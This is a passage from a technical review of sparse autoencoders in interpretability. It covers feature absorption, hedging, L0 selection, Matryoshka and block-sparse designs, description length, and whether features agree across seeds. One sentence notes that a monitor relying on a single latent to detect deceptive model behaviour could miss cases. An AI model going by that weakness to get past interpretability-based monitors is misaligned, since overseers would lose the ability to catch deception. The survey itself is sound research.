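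The counting argument explains why changing the number of latents or the L0 doesn't eliminate absorption. More latents mean more specific concepts that can absorb a general one, and a lower L0 makes each saved activation more valuable. Raising L0 reduces absorption but produces more false positives. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters, and the rare letter Z did best at the lowest L0.

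These gaps limit what people can do with a latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the right letter and switching on the one for another letter. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, and the edits worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. A monitor that relied on one latent to detect deceptive behaviour could miss some cases in a similar way.

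### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

The word "absorption" has also acquired a nearly opposite meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases where the specific latents disappear and one general latent remains. In their model, each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a private direction of length α, and k children are present at once. Using k child latents gives an exact reconstruction and an L0 penalty of λk. A single parent latent has a penalty of only λ, but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is cheaper when

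λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. With one child present, no penalty is high enough to favor the general latent, because one specific latent incurs the same penalty and leaves no error. In the first-letter task, each token is only one word, so only one child is present, and the formula is consistent with the specific latents found there.

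The evidence for the formula is uneven. Simulated costs agreed with it in all 30 settings, but Zhang and colleagues had derived the threshold from the same two costs that this test compares. Trained dictionaries switched within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. For the small language model Pythia-160m, they tested whether dictionaries favoured the general direction in the word families where the theory predicts it. The rank correlations on new families had the predicted sign, with magnitudes of 0.61 in layer 6 and 0.91 in layer 11. They developed this measure after finding that family size dominated their preregistered one, but they fixed it before testing the new families.

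### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Using a smaller dictionary with no child latent, in order to prevent absorption, does not leave a latent that represents only the parent. If only one latent is allowed for the same 100 inputs and its column is exactly the parent direction, the reconstruction misses the child on 20 inputs, for a total squared error of 20. Tilting the column about 13 degrees towards the child adds an error of about 4.2 over the 80 inputs with the parent alone, but reduces the error on the other 20 to about 11.1. The total of 15.3 is the lowest that one latent can reach, and its column then contains about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

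Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same proportion in a trained autoencoder with one latent. The effect, which they call *feature hedging*, comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder directions in the same way. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove it, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing the child into the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often.

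Ordinary correlation is enough to cause hedging. In another simulation, the second feature occurred on 20 per cent of the inputs with the first feature and 10 per cent of those without it. The single latent again included some of the second feature, although this time a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty did not prevent it. A dictionary with one latent for each feature recovered both correctly despite these correlations.

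To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens, then added 64 latents to a copy of each. They trained the originals and the enlarged copies on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent's column contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, the column should lose that part. The *hedging degree* is the average change in the old columns along the directions of the new latents, minus the change along random directions.

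On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew, but did not reach zero even at the largest size tested, 65,536. L0 had a smaller effect. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took the largest share from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link pages to style sheets and other files. The measurement assumes that absorption leaves the parent's column unchanged, as it did in the simulations. If absorption does change that column in real dictionaries, some of the measured change may come from absorption instead of hedging.

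Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption causes a latent that otherwise has the right direction to stay inactive on some inputs where its concept is present, while hedging makes the direction itself wrong. Since even very large dictionaries appear to miss some features, Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be common in dictionaries for language models.

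### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features together if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic data with five known features. Each feature occurred on 40 per cent of inputs, so an average of two were present, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK dictionary with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. Training changed the other four latents so that each included part of the feature correlated with them all.

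When two features were negatively correlated, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two subjects rarely appear together. Most pairs of subjects rarely do, so this kind of mixing could affect a large part of a dictionary.

A repeat of the experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary was correct. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5, every latent was wrong. Yet at an L0 of 5 the wrong dictionary had a lower mean squared error than the true features, 2.73 compared with 4.88. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the true one, though their latents barely resembled the features.

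This result casts doubt on how researchers usually compare autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at the same L0. When L0 is too low, they would reject the correct dictionary. This problem also affects the TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU comparisons described earlier.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find a better L0 without knowing the true features. An input should have almost no component along most latents' directions, because most concepts are absent from it. If the latents are mixtures, many of them will overlap with whatever is present. The procedure is:

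1. Train several dictionaries that differ only in L0.
2. For each one, subtract the decoder's offset from a batch of b activations and project the results onto every column.
3. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest and read off the value at position n × b, where n is about half the number of latents.
4. Look for the L0 at which this value is lowest, or for the point below which it rises sharply.

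On the data with 50 features, the value was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. If L0 changes during training, the direction of the change matters. Dictionaries that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the features, but those that started at 2 and moved up kept many incorrect latents.

The language-model tests used dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As an independent check, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well small groups of latents performed on more than 100 classification tasks. In layer 7 of Llama, the projection score had a clear minimum near an L0 of 200, where classification was also best. In layer 5 of Gemma, the score was nearly flat over a long range around its minimum, so they relied on the bend in the curve, which was again near 200. In layer 12 of Gemma, the score for BatchTopK dictionaries was lowest at an L0 of 200–250.

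Most of the public autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse and therefore contain mixed latents. The simulations strongly support the mechanism, but the estimate of how many dictionaries it affects is less secure. It extends results from three layers of two small models to a varied collection, and they call their own score an imperfect guide. Lower L0 values, between 25 and 100, worked better on the first-letter task. That task used one latent per letter and differently trained dictionaries, so the result doesn't refute the estimate of 200, but it does suggest that the best L0 depends on the concept and the test.

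Even within one dictionary, there may be no single L0 that is correct for every latent. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a second group had much larger values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU degraded less than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because it has a separate threshold for each latent.

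### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the nested Russian dolls. It arranges its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Bussmann and colleagues used five groups, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally all 65,536. The training loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

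The earlier counts show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains the parent latent but not the child latent. If the parent latent does not fire on the 20 shared inputs, the first group reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error is 40. If the parent latent fires, only the child's direction is missing, and the error is 20. Absorption still saves activations in the full dictionary, but it now adds 20 to the first group's error.

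Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These are the results with an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% more |

Substituting Matryoshka reconstructions into the language model damaged its predictions about as much as BatchTopK reconstructions did, at least at higher L0. The Matryoshka dictionaries also did better in tests that removed one concept and checked whether others remained. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, nearly all the Matryoshka scores improved or held steady, while those of other designs often declined. A language model rated Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents about equally interpretable.

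In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues could follow individual latents. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

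But the first group is itself a narrow dictionary, so its latents are subject to hedging. If that group has one latent, tilting the parent's column towards the child lowers the group's error from 20 to 15.3, by the same calculation as before. Chanin and colleagues conclude in their hedging study that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging. The absorption rate would not show this increase, because it records only whether the general latent is inactive.

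They propose giving the inner groups less weight. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount, so the two can cancel. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained five nested groups and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group. This did better than either equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder on classification, feature splitting and one test of concept removal, and absorption stayed low. A second removal test, which should measure much the same thing, gave better results with larger inner weights, and they could not explain the disagreement. They also found cases in which no single weight balances every latent.

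### Tied weights and newer proposals

Another proposal is to *tie* the weights, so that each latent encodes and decodes with the same direction. Full absorption in Chanin and colleagues' proof requires different directions, because the parent latent encodes with f₁ − f₂ but decodes with f₁. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that tying can therefore prevent absorption.

Absorption can still occur with tied weights under some activation rules. For example, a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 can have two tied latents of length 1, one pointing along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂. When only the parent is present, their raw values are 1 and 0.71, so the first latent fires. When both concepts are present, the values are 1 and 1.41, so only the second fires. Both reconstructions are exact, but the parent latent again fails to fire when the child is present. Tying also does not prevent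 hedging. In the hedging study's calculation for a tied autoencoder with one latent, the loss was lowest when the latent mixed the parent and child directions, with or without an L1 penalty.

Several proposals from 2026 build hierarchy or consistency among latents into training in other ways. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports absorption and splitting comparable to those of Matryoshka autoencoders, with slightly more overlap between latents. In the same tests, autoencoders based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, had more absorption and splitting than TopK autoencoders. *C²R* (2026) adds a term for consistency across samples to BatchTopK training. At L0 settings from 60 to 120, it had the lowest absorption and splitting among methods with high reconstruction accuracy. That comparison excludes Matryoshka autoencoders because they reconstruct less accurately.

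That exclusion is hard to justify on accuracy alone. If the L0 estimate of about 200 for Gemma 2 2B is roughly right, dictionaries with 60 to 120 active latents are sparse enough that the correct features can reconstruct worse than mixtures. A faithful code for the parent and child needs 120 activations where the absorbed code needs 100, which leaves fewer for everything else when the total is fixed. Any remedy that keeps general latents active will therefore probably lose some accuracy unless the researcher also raises L0.

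## Choosing a dictionary by description length

Reconstruction error and L0 are not enough to identify the best dictionary, because a dictionary with mixed latents can do well on both. A single measure has to express error, activity and dictionary size in the same unit, and description length does this by counting bits.

The idea comes from the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle in statistics, by which the best of several explanations that fit the data equally well is the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit. Ramirez and Sapiro applied it to sparse coding in 2012. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) extended it to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* and called the autoencoder with the shortest description at a given accuracy the *MDL-SAE*. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who can tolerate a small error. The sender transmits the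 dictionary once and then a code z for each activation, and the friend uses them to reconstruct the activations.

### The parts of the message

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the message into four parts. For a dictionary of m latents with k active, and a dataset of N activations, the bits per activation are

log₂ C(m, k) + values + residual + (dictionary ÷ N).

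C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify one of them. For example, picking one latent out of eight takes 3 bits. The next term covers the strengths of the active latents, rounded to some precision. The residual is what the reconstruction leaves out, down to the error the friend tolerates. The last term is the dictionary itself, shared among all N activations.

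Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the residual. They compare only dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, so the error is a condition for entering the comparison. They also drop the dictionary term, since the sender transmits the dictionary once and its share per activation shrinks as the dataset grows. What remains is the cost of the codes, for which they give a rough upper limit of

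L0 × (B + log₂ m),

where B is the number of bits per strength. Halving L0 halves this cost, while doubling m adds only one bit for each active latent.

Description length can also distinguish between codes that have the same L0 and the same error. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* (2024) considers a dictionary with directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. The activation f₁ + f₂ can be coded as one unit each of f₁ and f₂, or as (1 + α)f₁ + f₃. Both codes have an L0 of 2 and zero error, but they use different pairs of latents and so explain the activation differently. If f₁ usually fires at a strength near 1, a good coding scheme gives that strength a short codeword and gives 4 (the strength when α = 3) a long one, so the first code takes fewer bits. The post found approximately this arrangement in a public dictionary for Gemma 2, where the automatic labels for f₁ and f₂ concerned symbols and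 the label for f₃ concerned expressions of inability. But α was only 0.01 there, so f₂ and f₃ pointed in almost the same direction, and the example is at least as much evidence that the labels are unreliable as that the two codes give different explanations.

### Coloured shapes in bits

We can calculate the description length of the coloured shapes exactly. Suppose the nine objects are equally common and every active latent has the value 1. The values then take no bits, and neither dictionary leaves a residual, so we only need to count the bits that specify the active latents and the dictionary.

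The attribute dictionary activates 2 of its 6 latents on each input. There are 15 possible pairs, so identifying one takes log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. The combination dictionary activates 1 of 9, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. It uses 0.74 fewer bits per input but has three extra directions to transmit. If each direction has 768 entries (the width of GPT-2 small) at 16 bits per entry, the extra directions take 3 × 768 × 16 = 36,864 bits. The combination dictionary therefore gives the shorter total message once there are more than about 50,000 inputs.

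However, the 15 pairs include some that never occur, such as red with green. A scheme designed for exactly one colour and one shape uses log₂ 3 bits for each, which again gives a total of 3.17 bits. The two dictionaries then use the same number of bits per input, so the attribute dictionary gives the shorter message for any amount of data because it has fewer directions. Two other schemes based on formulas from Ayonrinde and colleagues give different crossing points.

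| How the sender identifies the active latents | Attribute dictionary | Combination dictionary | Combination dictionary shorter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the number of each active latent | 5.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 18,432 inputs |
| Sends on or off for each latent separately | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits | about 37,600 inputs |
| Picks one subset of the right size | 3.91 bits | 3.17 bits | about 50,000 inputs |
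| Sends one colour and one shape | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | never |

The data and the dictionaries are the same in every row. Which dictionary has the shorter description therefore depends on the coding scheme, which contains assumptions about which latents can occur together.

The amount of data also matters. For five attributes with four values each, choosing 5 of 20 latents takes 13.92 bits per input, while choosing 1 of 1,024 takes 10. The 1,004 extra directions take about 12.3 million bits to store, so the combination dictionary gives a shorter total description after roughly 3.1 million inputs. Researchers often train dictionaries for language models on billions of activations. At that scale, the bits for storing a dictionary hardly affect the total, so minimising description length does not imply having few latents.

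### MDL-SAEs in practice

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the principle with three ways to transmit activations from GPT-2 small, using 7 bits per number. A public autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1 and, by their count, takes 13,993 bits. They concede that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93 per cent of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing.

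The last figure needs a larger correction. Identifying one sequence among all possible sequences takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. In the comments on a forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, the authors explain that they multiplied this number by 7. Their own formula instead adds 7 bits for the strength, which gives 2,006 bits. With this correction, the one-latent code is still longer than the autoencoder's but much shorter than the raw activations.

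A dictionary also does not need a latent for every possible sequence. It could have one for each activation in the dataset, as in Dorrell's optimal solution for very large dictionaries. With a billion activations, identifying the right latent takes only 30 bits. But this dictionary is too large, because each activation adds its own direction, which takes 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. The dictionary term is safe to ignore when a fixed dictionary serves many activations, but here it rules out memorising the dataset.

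For a test on real data, Ayonrinde and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fix the error that counts as acceptable, here a mean squared error of 0.0150.
2. Train BatchTopK dictionaries with many combinations of width and L0, and keep those that reach this error.
3. Round the strengths as coarsely as possible without noticeably raising the error. About 5 bits per active latent were enough.
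4. Measure how often each latent takes each rounded value, and compute the average number of bits that an ideal scheme would need for it.
5. Add up the latents and choose the dictionary with the smallest total.

A dictionary of intermediate width had the smallest total description length, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries with a high L0 had latents for small fragments of digits, and most of their bits went to encoding how strongly each latent was active. Wider dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and identifying the active latents took more bits than the lower L0 saved. An L0 penalty alone would have favoured these wider dictionaries.

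Strokes are a sensible answer, and nobody told the procedure to look for them. But this is one small dataset at one error level. In the same forum discussion, an author expected that one dictionary might need fewer bits at a coarse error and another at a fine one, though the team had not tested this rigorously. Step 2 is also expensive, because it requires training a whole family of dictionaries to the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the bit count to the training loss instead. (Other researchers have made description length a training loss for whole networks or applied it to the mechanisms in a network's weights, where the message describes something other than activations.)

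Short messages are also not necessarily readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents better than the original file does. MDL-SAEs therefore also require *independent additivity*, which means that a person must be able to interpret each latent separately and combine the interpretations, as one combines "big", "blue" and "ball". A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress activations further, but the meaning of one latent could then depend on all the others. Independent additivity also requires the number of bits in a code to be the sum of the bits for each latent.

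### When splitting shortens the message

Counting bits sometimes favours general latents in cases where counting active latents (L0) never would. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. A dictionary can represent them with two latents, one per concept, or with three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent dictionary always has a lower L0, because an input with both concepts activates one latent instead of two.

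Its description is shorter only if A and B occur together often enough. Suppose each concept is present on 10 per cent of inputs. Both are present on 1 per cent of inputs if they are independent, and on 5 per cent if B is present in half of the inputs that contain A.

| | Average L0, two latents | Average L0, three latents | Bits per input, two latents | Bits per input, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
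| Both present on 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Both present on 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

When concepts are independent, splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the message. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* adds that fixing the dictionary's size makes the test stricter, because a latent for "A and B" takes a slot that could hold a direction the dictionary still lacks.

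This rule gives less protection against absorption. In the earlier example, the parent concept "starts with S" applies to 100 inputs and its child "short" applies to 20 of them. If there are 1,000 inputs in total and the sender transmits each latent separately, the message takes about 610 bits without absorption and 544 bits with it. Description length therefore favors absorption under this scheme, as the L1 penalty does.

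Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical scheme that reverses this ranking. The sender first transmits whether the parent is present and, only if it is, whether the child is too. For the same example, this takes 541 bits. They show that the hierarchical scheme always needs fewer bits than separate messages about an absorbed pair, even though its L0 is higher. In this case it saves only about 2.4 bits per 1,000 inputs. Even that saving would disappear if the scheme for the absorbed pair accounted for the two latents never firing together, because both schemes would then convey the same three possibilities (neither, the parent alone, or both) in the fewest possible bits. The argument for the general latent therefore depends on building the hierarchy into the dictionary, just as the coloured shapes example depended on a scheme with one colour and one shape.

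### A penalty on each latent that is ever used

Another way to keep a dictionary small is to charge for each latent once, however many inputs it serves. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, add such a charge to the usual objective. They collect the coefficients in a table R, with a row for each latent and a column for each input, and minimise

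‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢⱼ|.

Here X contains the data, and the last term adds up the largest coefficient in each row. A latent that never fires adds nothing. Once a latent fires at strength 1 on some input, it can fire at up to that strength on any other without increasing this term. The term therefore favors reusing latents that are already active and leaving the rest at zero.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the new term as the length of the model description, and the error and L1 terms as the length of the data description. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the same objective similarly, with separate lengths for the residual, the coefficients and introducing each latent. Both interpretations are loose, because a sum of coefficients measures their size, not the number of bits needed to describe them.

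Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two image collections, CIFAR-100 (photographs of objects) and SVHN (house numbers). They cut greyscale images into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, trained dictionaries of 128 latents on 20,000 patches and measured the error on 2,000 others. On CIFAR-100, adding the extra term to the L1 penalty reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.112 to 0.099, or by about 12 per cent. On SVHN, it reduced the error from 0.094 to 0.090. Their abstract reports a 20 per cent reduction, which is larger than either of these. They also report that the method uses fewer than a tenth of the latents, which would be at most 12 of the 128.

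If training finds the best solution, an unpenalised dictionary can reconstruct the training patches at least as well as a penalised one. The added penalty must therefore improve reconstruction either by helping the dictionary perform better on new patches or by making optimisation easier. In the same experiment, removing both penalties gave the highest error, 0.117.

For the coloured shapes, the new term favours the attribute dictionary. With columns of length 1, the row maxima add up to 6 for the attribute dictionary and to 9 × √2, or about 12.7, for the combination dictionary. But the L1 term grows with every input, while the row maxima do not. The attribute dictionary's L1 penalty is larger by about 0.59λ₁ on each input, while its penalty on the row maxima is smaller by about 6.7λ₂ in total. With Zhao and colleagues' recommended values of λ₁ = 1.31 and λ₂ = 1, and ignoring shrinkage, the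 combination dictionary has the lower total penalty from the ninth input onward. A penalty on the latents ever used therefore keeps a dictionary small on a large dataset only if λ₂ grows with the data. Counting the bits needed to store a dictionary has the same weakness.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

All these counts assume that a concept is a single direction with a strength, but some concepts appear to need more than one dimension. Researchers have found that language models arrange days of the week, years and colours in circles, so that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. A circle spans two dimensions, and a point's position on the circle indicates which day, year or colour it represents.

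Reconstructing every point on a circle of radius 1 with an error of at most 0.05 takes 63 latents if only one may be active at a time. A point at an angle θ from a latent's direction has an error of at least sin θ, so each latent covers about 2.87 degrees on either side. If two latents may be active, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because a point between any two of them is a sum of positive amounts of both. A *block*, a group of directions that switch on and off together and have freely varying coordinates, needs only the two axes of the plane.

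| Dictionary | Directions stored | Active on one input |
|---|---|---|
| One latent at a time | 63 | 1 latent |
| Two latents at a time | 3 | 2 latents |
| A two-dimensional block | 2 | 1 block |

The 63 latents would be a severe case of feature splitting, and the number grows quickly with dimension. By simple geometry, the surface of a sphere needs at least about 1,600 latents at the same error. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, for a concept with d dimensions and at most k active latents, the number of directions needed grows exponentially with (d − k)/k and falls to d once k reaches d.

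An L1 penalty pushes training away from the more compact dictionary. With three directions, the coefficients for a point on the circle add up to between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.65. With 63 directions, they add up to about 1. The penalty is larger when a point has to be built from two directions, as it was for the red square. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary containing the true axes is unstable under the L1 objective, because it can be changed continuously towards narrower latents with the loss falling throughout. Allowing a larger L0 would make splitting unnecessary, but training with an L1 penalty would still favour it.

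The number of bits again depends on the coding scheme. Identifying one of 63 latents takes 5.98 bits. Rounding the block's two coordinates to a square grid fine enough to give the same error takes 29 levels per coordinate, or 9.72 bits in total. The narrow latents need 61 more directions than the block, which add about 750,000 bits at 768 entries of 16 bits each. Their shorter codes save that many bits after about 200,000 inputs. If the sender instead transmits only the angle, the block also needs 5.98 bits per input, and its total message is always shorter because it has fewer directions to send.

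### Blocks in place of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi propose subspace-aware autoencoders (SASA), in which each dictionary unit is a group of several directions and the autoencoder selects a fixed number of groups for each input. A penalty reduces the number of dimensions a group uses when it has more than its concept needs. They prove that the best solution represents a whole concept with one group if the group has at least as many dimensions as the concept.

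They illustrated this with a circle, a sphere and a helix, placed in a 64-dimensional space with 5 per cent noise. Five standard designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of similar latents. SASA used one group for each shape, with the same total number of directions. They report that on GPT-2 and the larger Mistral-7B, SASA had less splitting and absorption than standard autoencoders and used about half as much training data.

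Fel and colleagues reach a similar design by assuming that each activation is a sum of points from a few *manifolds*, which are curved shapes, such as circles, that each fit in a small subspace. Few manifolds are present at once, but there is no reason to expect the coordinates of a point on a manifold to be sparse. Their *block-sparse featurizers* therefore penalise or limit the number of active blocks and let the coordinates inside each one vary freely, including below zero. Selection depends only on a block's overall strength, so the choice of axes within the block doesn't matter. One of the three versions they tested also keeps the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

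On synthetic data, where Fel and colleagues knew the correct manifolds, the three versions recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold. The best possible score was 99 per cent, and a TopK autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. MFA, another design with multidimensional units, recovered only 38 per cent, because it treats each activation as coming from one subspace, and these activations were sums of several. Its score rose to 88 per cent when the researchers added the contributions of its subspaces together.

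Description length is useful for choosing the block dimension. Reconstruction always improves as blocks get larger, so it cannot determine the choice alone. Larger blocks add coordinates to transmit, but they reduce the residual and the number of bits needed to identify what is active. For instance, choosing 6 directions out of 12 takes 9.85 bits, while choosing 2 blocks out of 4, each with three directions, takes 2.58.

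Fel and colleagues applied this count to DINOv3, an image model from Meta. To decide how much error to tolerate, they rounded its activations more and more coarsely and checked how its performance changed. The model classified images and marked out objects almost as well when 20 per cent of the variance was lost, but its depth estimates tolerated a loss of only about 10 per cent. At both levels of error, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size was slightly smaller in larger dictionaries.

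A separate measurement supports that range. The *stable rank* of a block is the total variance of its contributions divided by the variance along their strongest direction. It is 1 for a single direction and 3 for three equally strong ones. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. Stable rank gives little weight to weak directions, so it can understate how many directions a block uses.

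InceptionV1, an older image network, provides an example. Researchers had found neurons in it that respond to curves, each over a limited range of orientations. Sparse autoencoders filled in most of the gaps between these ranges, but still used many latents that each covered a narrow range. A single 16-dimensional block covered every orientation. Over one full turn of a curve, 59 per cent of the block's variance was in a pattern that went around a circle once, 18 per cent in one that went around twice, and 12 per cent in one that went around three times. These patterns occupy six dimensions, two for each circle, but the stable rank is only about 3.4 if the first circle's variance is split equally between its two dimensions.

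*Bilinear autoencoders* represent such concepts with latents that depend on products of pairs of linear measurements of the activation. A single latent can therefore compute a² + b², where a and b are the coordinates in a plane. This sum is the same at every point on a circle centered at the origin, so the latent can detect the concept regardless of the position on the circle. Finding the position requires other products, such as ab and a² − b². These still cannot distinguish a point from the one directly opposite, because reversing the signs of both a and b leaves every product unchanged. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* mentions bilinear structures as a possible compromise between linear decoders, whose latents people can interpret one at a time, and unrestricted nonlinear decoders.

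Blocks also change how concepts are counted. The six latents of the attribute dictionary can form two blocks, one with the three colour directions and one with the three shape directions. Both blocks are active on every input, so identifying them takes no bits, and specifying the position inside each takes log₂ 3 bits. The total is 3.17 bits, the same as for the scheme with one colour and one shape, but the dictionary's units are now "colour" and "shape". A dictionary can therefore describe the same nine objects with nine, six or two concepts, with the same reconstruction error.

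## Whether different training runs find the same features

Several dictionaries for the same activations can score almost equally well on a sparsity objective, so which one training returns may depend partly on chance. Training starts from random weights generated from a number called the *seed*. If a minimal set of concepts exists and training finds it, two runs with different seeds should learn the same latents. Runs with different dictionary sizes or different training text should also have much of the set in common. Researchers have tested all three kinds of agreement.

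### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42 per cent of the latents met this standard. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent did.

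Training more dictionaries still left many latents unmatched. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell more slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on short strings inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who studied only the first dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the second lacked this latent.

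Agreement between runs depends on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and at higher k, and more after longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity, which helps to explain some earlier, more encouraging results. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found counterparts for 94 per cent of latents when it compared dictionaries of equal size for GPT-2 small. Those dictionaries used an L1 penalty, and the paper compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test.

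Agreement between public dictionaries can also mislead if their training started from the same random seed. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope autoencoder from the same seed.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. Dorrell proves that a sufficiently large dictionary would remove this difficulty, because every local optimum of the ideal L1 problem would then be a global one. But the proof requires N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, or about 500 billion latents for a million activations.

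### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). Training again with a different random seed tests whether the set is unique. They tested completeness and atomicity with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

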